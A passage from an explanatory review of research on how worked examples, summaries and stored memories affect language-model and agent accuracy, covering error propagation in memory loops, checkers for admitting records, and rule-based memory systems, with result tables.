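Removing the demonstration before the model wrote its final answer recovered part of the loss. Wang and colleagues then built a longer procedure, in which the model compares the two problems, identifies which techniques carry over, and solves the new problem with only that analysis in view. This beat the zero-shot baseline, raising a 7-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2025 from 42.0 to 48.0 percent. But the procedure calls the model three times with the problem in the input, and a majority vote over three independent attempts reached 46.7 percent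 without demonstrations. The demonstrations could therefore account for only 1.3 points of the gain, which is less than half a problem on a set of 30.

Other tests found similar losses or no gain:

- *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) fetched eight worked examples for each problem and found that strong models mostly did no better than with none. It concludes that the examples mainly teach the format of an answer.
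- In *Absurd World* (2026), a test of reasoning about deliberately unrealistic situations, the DeepSeek-R1-0528 model fell from a perfect score to between 88 and 98 percent with examples, depending on the rules.
- The team behind *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a base model (one that its developers have not yet trained to act as an assistant), found that demonstrations can limit how long a model reasons on hard problems. They tested those problems zero-shot. On MATH-500, longer worked examples generally led to better scores.

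The AliceAI finding suggests that models use the length of an example to judge how much to write. If so, a history of short reference answers could make a model reason too briefly even when all those answers are correct.

Demonstrations can still help a lot when they contain information the model needs. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), models had to track positions in a graph that only the prompt described, and were told to answer without explanation. With 32 demonstrations, GPT-6.1-Terra scored more than 80 percent. Its reasoning was switched off, so the demonstrations couldn't shorten it.

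### Length as an explanation of EvaLearn's losses

In *EvaLearn*, three demonstrations lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on logical reasoning even though the prompts were short, so an overfull context window can't explain the drop. Even the six problems before the last one in a sequence would together average less than 3,000 words.

Shorter thinking may explain some of DeepSeek-R1's loss, since a few hundred tokens were enough to shorten Qwen3.5-27B's thinking, but it probably doesn't explain all of it. DeepSeek-R1 lost 18 points after EvaLearn's three demonstrations, while the models that read Shakespeare before olympiad problems lost at most 10, after a text about thirty times as long. The content of the demonstrations, such as their brief answers or a poor match with the new puzzle, seems to have contributed to the loss. Counting DeepSeek-R1's reasoning tokens under each condition would show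 how much of the loss accompanied shorter thinking. The same count for o3-mini, which gained from its history, would be a useful comparison.

### One past experience or four

Extra records can also contradict each other. In *SWE-Exp*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) built an agent that repairs real software using earlier repairs. A model turns each past attempt, successful or not, into a short account of how the agent understood the problem and what kind of change it made. For a new problem, the system fetches the ten most similar accounts, has a model pick the most useful one, and rewrites it to fit.

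The test used 500 problems and the model DeepSeek-V3.

| Past experiences in use | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 37.2 or 37.8 |
| One | 42.0 |
| Two | 39.8 |
| Four | 39.0 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that a single experience is best and that more distract the agent. But the difference between one and two is 11 problems, and the standard error is about 3 points, or 15 problems, if the runs count as separate samples. The gain from one experience over none is 21 to 24 problems, since the paper gives two figures for the run without experience. That is better evidence but not decisive. No amount of experience lowered accuracy below that of the run without any, so this isn't negative transfer.

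The agent also solved different problems in different runs. It solved at least 186 problems in each setting, but only 131 problems were solved in all of them. Some of this variation will be due to the experiences and some to chance.

The form of the experiences may matter as much as their number. When Chen and colleagues replaced the extracted accounts with the original problem and its correct patch, the agent solved 36.0 percent of problems, slightly fewer than with no experience. In an early version, they had the planning part of the agent cite past experience in its reasoning, and it kept relying on that experience even after exploring the code had given it better information. Putting the experience in the prompt without requiring the agent to use it worked best.

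### Summaries and full histories

The obvious way to shorten a history without dropping records is to summarise it. In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects retries by comparing pairs of runs that differed only in whether the prompt contained all the earlier attempts or a summary of them. Models had up to five or ten attempts at a problem, with feedback after each failure.

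| Benchmark | Pairs of runs | Change in success with a summary (points) |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 360 | −14.4 |
| ResearchRubrics (research reports) | 180 | −7.2 |
| CLBench DKR (reasoning from supplied knowledge) | 180 | −6.1 |
| AdvancedIF (following instructions) | 200 | −0.5 |
| HumanEval Pro (programming) | 800 | +0.5 |
| MBPP Pro (programming) | 800 | +1.8 |

Summaries had little effect in programming but did a lot of harm on the medical questions. The HealthBench figure comes from only two models and 60 tasks, so its 360 pairs are less independent than they look, but the loss is large. This may be because a HealthBench answer has to meet many requirements at once. Yen and colleagues found that revisions often fix what the feedback mentioned but break something that was right before, and a summary may leave out the wording that had satisfied the grader. However,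 AdvancedIF also checks many requirements, and summaries did almost no harm there.

When a model retries a problem, a summary of its earlier attempt can easily omit something useful, because every detail is about that problem. This is less likely when the model moves on to a different problem, since most of those details are irrelevant to it. Zhang and colleagues tested this second case by having a model compare several attempts at each training problem and write short lessons, which then replaced the worked solutions in the prompt. They selected four combinations of model and task to show two contrasting patterns. All figures are percentages.

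| Task and model | No examples | Three correct solutions | Lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Ministral-3-8B | 87.5 | 68.1 | 88.3 |
| Following instructions, Gemma 4 E4B | 39.8 | 34.6 | 41.6 |
| MATH-500, Gemma 4 E4B | 67.7 | 77.9 | 73.8 |
| Finding a name in a list, Qwen3-8B | 31.3 | 46.1 | 37.7 |

The lessons removed the harm that full solutions caused in some cases, but added little further benefit. They also kept only part of the gain in cases where full solutions helped.

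Even that partial gain may have little to do with mathematics, because most of it came from the lessons reminding Gemma to put its final answer in the box that the instructions required. Gemma often left the answer out of the box, and the grading program then marked it wrong. When Zhang and colleagues had another model find the answers in Gemma's failed responses, Gemma's score before any lessons rose to about 91 percent, and the gain from the lessons shrank from 6.1 points to 1.5.

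## When answers are stored and reused: errors that accumulate

A flawed answer in a prompt can make the next answer worse, but the harm ends with the conversation unless a program saves the model's answers and retrieves them for later problems. Flawed answers then become examples for new ones. Accuracy can fall in a similar way when a model keeps refining its own draft, but stored answers carry errors from one problem to the next.

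### The storage loop

Most memories of this kind work in five steps:

1. A new problem arrives, and the program fetches the records whose problems resemble it most.
2. The program puts those records in the prompt.
3. The model answers, often along the lines of the fetched answers.
4. The program stores the new problem and answer, either always or only if a checker approves.
5. In some systems, the program also deletes old records.

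Step 4 completes the feedback loop. Ida (2026), in slides for a Japanese reading group on language processing (*最先端NLP勉強会2026*), points out that related techniques lack this step. Document search draws on a store that the model doesn't write to, and people choose ordinary demonstrations by hand.

In the fence problem from the beginning, the model divided 20 metres by 4 and answered 5 posts instead of 6. Suppose the program stores this answer without feedback. The next problem is about a 30-metre fence with a post every 5 metres. The model follows the record and answers 6 instead of 7, and the program stores that too. For a third fence problem, the program now fetches two wrong records with the same mistake.

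A calculation with invented numbers shows how one wrong record can lead to more. A memory starts with ten records of one kind of problem. For each new problem, the program fetches one record at random and stores the model's answer as a new record. The model makes a mistake 10 percent of the time after a right record and 80 percent of the time after a wrong one. When the memory reaches 100 records, it will contain about 16.5 wrong ones on average if all ten were right at the start, and about 21.5 if one was wrong. The difference is about five records, including the original wrong one, and it grows to about 25 when the memory reaches 1,000.

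In the long run, the share w of wrong records settles where

w = 0.1·(1 − w) + 0.8·w

which gives w = 1/3, whether or not the memory started with a mistake. The model's error rate is then also one third, compared with 10 percent if the program had kept only the ten right records and never added to them. So the first wrong record speeds up the decline, but the loop would produce one anyway.

### Do answers follow the records?

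Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied this loop in four agents, mainly with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. They first posted the study in May 2025. The agents were:

- RegAgent, which predicts the output of a hidden linear function from a list of numbers;
- EHRAgent, which writes code to answer questions about electronic health records;
- AgentDriver, which plans a car's path;
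- CIC-IoT Agent, which identifies attacks from features of network traffic.

For each new problem, Xiong and colleagues measured how similar it was to the closest fetched record, and how similar the agent's answer was to the answer in that record. For EHRAgent, they compared the questions by meaning and the answers with a program that detects plagiarised code. More similar problems tended to get more similar answers, a pattern they call experience-following.

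That correlation alone doesn't show that the agents copied, because similar problems often have similar right answers. A test with AgentDriver is better evidence. Xiong and colleagues added random noise to the driving plans in its starting memory and added no new records. Although they changed only the stored answers, performance dropped quickly within 500 problems.

### Which answers to add

They then varied what entered the memory. The table shows success rates in percent, as Ida gives them for the published version. The "fixed" memory contains only correct records and never grows. The first checker is GPT-4o-mini, the second is GPT-4.1-mini, and the third is GPT-4.1-mini after training on 300 labelled examples. The strict checker stands in for a human expert by comparing each answer with the correct one. (RegAgent's checkers are instead limits on the size of the error, which get tighter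 from the first to the strict one.)

| What enters the memory | RegAgent | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (fixed) | 67.5 | 16.8 | 40.1 | 71.5 |
| Every answer | 55.5 | 13.1 | 32.3 | 59.9 |
| Answers the first checker accepts | 63.2 | 26.2 | 36.9 | 74.0 |
| Answers the second checker accepts | 65.8 | 32.2 | 40.0 | 68.8 |
| Answers the third checker accepts | 67.4 | 34.7 | 47.4 | 79.5 |
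| Answers the strict checker accepts | 71.0 | 38.5 | 51.0 | 85.4 |

All four agents did 4 to 12 points worse when they stored every answer than when they stored no new ones. All four did best with the strict checker. In between, better checkers mostly gave better results, though CIC-IoT Agent did 5 points worse with the second checker than with the first. Every run used a memory, so the losses are relative to a good fixed memory and don't establish negative transfer.

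### Two ways a record does harm

Xiong and colleagues call the first failure error propagation. A mistake in a stored answer leads to a mistake in a new one, which the program then stores. To measure this, they compared each arrangement with an error-free version, which fetched the same examples but replaced the model's stored answers with correct ones. The gap between the two kept growing for AgentDriver when it stored everything or used a weak checker. A fixed number of bad records would give a roughly constant gap, so the growth is good evidence that stored mistakes were causing new ones.

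With the strict checker, the gap closed, and after about 2,000 problems AgentDriver did better than its error-free version. Ida suggests this is because the reference for driving is a human's path, which may not be the best one to show a model. The same can't happen with RegAgent, because its correct answers are exact.

The second failure, misaligned experience replay, involves records that look correct but are poor examples. Xiong and colleagues found them among the records that the program deleted because of later results. These records resembled the new problems about as much as the surviving records did, but the agent's answers resembled the stored answers much less. This may be because the old and new problems looked alike but needed different solutions, as with the fence and the pond. Ida notes that the experiments can't show whether a record was bad or was retrieved for the wrong problem,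 and that better retrieval might prevent some of these failures.

### Which records to delete

The agents were tested with three rules for deleting records. The first deletes records that the program has rarely fetched over a set period. The second uses later results to judge a record's quality without extra labeling. Once the program has fetched a record at least five times, it deletes the record if the average result on those problems is too low. For EHRAgent with the strict checker, the cutoff is 0.7, so the program would delete a record it had fetched for six problems if the agent solved only two of them. The third rule deletes a record if either of the others would.

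These are the success rates with the strict checker, again from Ida's slides. (EHRAgent's rate without deletion differs slightly from the one in the previous table.)

| Deletion rule | RegAgent | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0 | 38.7 | 51.0 | 85.4 |
| Rarely fetched | 67.7 | 38.6 | 50.9 | 80.8 |
| Poor later results | 69.8 | 42.1 | 51.8 | 89.6 |
| Either | 66.6 | 42.3 | 50.0 | 85.5 |

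Deleting records with poor later results improved EHRAgent and CIC-IoT Agent by about 4 points and made little difference to the other two. The main benefit of the combined rule is a smaller memory. In the May 2025 version of the study, the rule cut EHRAgent's memory from 1,012 records to 248 while accuracy rose.

Whether deletion helps also depends on the checker. In the May 2025 version, when the GPT-4o-mini judge decided both what to add and what to delete, deleting records with poor results lowered AgentDriver's success rate from 37.0 to 34.0 percent and CIC-IoT Agent's from 60.7 to 53.1 percent. Even with a perfect checker, later results are only an indirect measure of a record's quality. A correct record can have poor later results because the program fetches it for hard problems, and deleting it would remove help where the agent needs it most.

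### Rules that seem to confirm themselves

Many newer systems store rules drawn from past runs instead of the runs themselves. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe error reproduction, in which an error in a rule can persist after the rule itself is gone.

In an invented example, a household agent finds a mug in a cabinet twice, and a model infers the rule "search the cabinets first". Later runs follow the rule. Some succeed after a detour through the cabinets, and the program stores them. The successful runs now all start with the cabinets, so when the model next looks for patterns in them, it infers the same rule from what looks like more evidence, even though none of those runs tested another starting point. Deleting the rule would leave the runs it shaped and any rules the model had since inferred from them.

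Wang and colleagues' alternative, Anti-Persistence, keeps the raw runs and their outcomes but throws away every rule after one use. For each new task the agent chooses one of four options: read similar past runs directly, or have a model extract action patterns from successes, a general strategy from successes, or warnings from failures. It picks the option with the highest score, where

score = average reward on similar tasks + 0.5·√(ln N / n)

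N is the number of similar past tasks it consults, up to ten, and n is how many of them used that option. The second term favours options with few tries. The reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, minus 0.05 if the option needed an extra model call.

They tested this on ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and WebShop, a simulated online shop. In each of ten rounds, the agents attempted 50 training tasks and updated their memory, then took a test on separate tasks with the memory frozen. The table gives success rates in percent after the tenth round, averaged over three repetitions.

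| Model and benchmark | No memory | Stored runs | Stored rules | Both | Runs and temporary rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, ALFWorld | 29.3 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 33.3 | 54.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout, WebShop | 33.3 | 45.3 | 37.3 | 35.3 | 46.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout, ScienceWorld | 9.4 | 20.0 | 18.9 | 7.2 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 70.4 | 84.4 | 84.7 | 81.9 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 36.0 | 50.7 | 38.3 | 47.0 | 54.0 |
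| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ScienceWorld | 27.2 | 43.8 | 34.0 | 36.3 | 52.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B, ALFWorld | 72.7 | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.3 | 97.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B, WebShop | 43.3 | 48.0 | 45.3 | 51.3 | 53.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B, ScienceWorld | 44.2 | 51.7 | 46.7 | 56.3 | 54.1 |

Stored rules did worse than stored runs in seven of nine cases but better than no memory in all nine, so the paper's title overstates this result. Storing both did worse than the baseline only for Llama on ScienceWorld. The clearest negative transfer came from ExpeL, an earlier system that stores general lessons. It lowered Llama's success rate on ALFWorld from 29.3 to 7.2 percent.

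If errors built up from round to round, stored rules should fall further behind over time, but the curves over ten rounds don't show this consistently. Llama with both kinds of memory declined in later rounds, mostly on ScienceWorld, where by the end it was making only 1.15 model calls per task. It may have been giving up almost at once, which is a different problem from following a bad rule.

A narrower comparison changed only whether the program kept each rule after using it. Discarding the rules raised Llama's success from 26.7 to 54.7 percent on ALFWorld and from 34.0 to 46.3 percent on WebShop. Qwen gained 3.3 and 6.7 points. This is good evidence against keeping such rules, but the harm might come only from the program reusing a rule on a different task from the one the model wrote it for.

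Wang and colleagues also looked directly for inherited errors. They flagged a rule if agents did at least 5 points worse on test tasks where they had fetched it than on the rest. In most of six settings, rules drawn from runs that had used a flagged rule were flagged more often than other rules, by up to 55 points. The same pattern could appear if agents keep fetching the same family of rules for hard tasks, and the paper doesn't report how many rules were in each group. Wang and colleagues call the result descriptive.

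A single false rule may not be very harmful by itself. On 30 tasks in AppWorld, Qwen succeeded 23 percent of the time without rules, 40 percent with correct rules written by GPT-5.5, and 20 percent with deliberately wrong ones. It completed about one fewer task with the wrong rules than with none.

### Would a good enough checker solve the problem?

The strict checker's success suggests that better checking is enough, and the invented memory example from earlier supports this up to a point. If a checker rejects four fifths of wrong answers and mistakenly rejects one fifth of right ones, the long-run share of wrong records falls from 33 percent to 3.4 percent. The model's error rate falls to about 12 percent, close to the 10 percent it would have with a clean memory.

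But that assumes the checker's mistakes are independent of the model's. If the checker instead misses every wrong answer that followed a wrong record, perhaps because it is a similar model and accepts the same argument, the share of wrong records rises to 41 percent. That is worse than with no checker, because the checker still discards a fifth of the right answers.

Real checkers vary a lot in accuracy. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a test of agents that operate desktop software, a language model judging 120 completed tasks agreed with human verdicts on 95 of them, while a program that read the application's actual state agreed on 113. What the checker can see matters as much as how capable it is. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted faults in correct runs of a simulated support desk. A 14-billion-parameter judge that saw only the request and the final reply flagged 34 to 76 percent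 of the runs with each of four types of fault that left the reply unchanged. It flagged the original, correct runs just as often, so it was not detecting the faults. When told to check each step, the same model caught every fault of these types and flagged none of 100 correct runs.

A checker can also approve harmful lessons if it only reruns the original problem. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) finds that errors accumulate when agents keep lessons because those lessons improved the episode they came from. Many of these lessons helped on similar tasks but did harm on tasks just outside their scope, and broad, vague lessons did the most harm.

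Checking the rules themselves helps somewhat. When GPT-5.5 judged each new rule before it entered Qwen's memory, success on WebShop rose from 38.7 to 46.0 percent. But when Wang and colleagues added the approved rules to Anti-Persistence as a permanent layer, that method's success fell from 56.0 to 44.0 percent. They didn't report the variation between runs for this test, but a drop of 12 points suggests that rules can pass a strong checker and still lower success.

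Another option is to store the checker's scores with each record. In *MemGuard* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a model scores each run from 1 to 5 on four criteria, such as whether the evidence supports the result. MemGuard converts the scores to a scale from 0 to 1 and averages them, and a record becomes active only if the average is at least 0.70 and the checker's confidence is at least 0.60. A record with three scores of 4 and one of 3 averages 0.69, so it wouldn't qualify. The stored scores also affect later retrieval, merging and deletion. MemGuard beat a version that used the checker only to decide which records to admit in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

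Even when a check lets through only correct solutions, the lessons a model draws from them can be unreliable. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, gave GPT-5.4 correct solutions to 19 visual puzzles that it had already solved without a memory, and had it rewrite its lessons after each puzzle. After ten passes it solved 10 of the 19. When it wrote its lessons once, from all the solutions together, it still solved all 19. In ten repetitions on a wider set of 33 puzzles, its average accuracy fell from 58.5 percent without a memory to 38.5 percent after ten passes.

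Agents that managed their own memory showed a milder version of this. The table gives accuracy in percent on the same kind of puzzle.

| Model | No memory | Best point | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

Two of the four ended 10 points below their baseline, although Claude Sonnet 5 kept some of its gain. The highest of many measurements is partly luck, so measuring the fall from that point exaggerates it. This does not affect the comparison with no memory.

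*Hippo* (2026) reports that accumulating experience without consolidating it can also make an agent perform worse than it would with no memory. This looks like the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues found, which was that models did damage by rewriting their lessons after every puzzle. *Hippo*'s remedy may avoid some of that damage because it compares several attempts at the same task before revising the memory. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, agents that could choose to keep raw records were twice as accurate as agents forced to rewrite them, and banning rewriting altogether worked about as well as giving agents the choice. They don't consider a ban a permanent solution, because a memory of raw records grows with every task.
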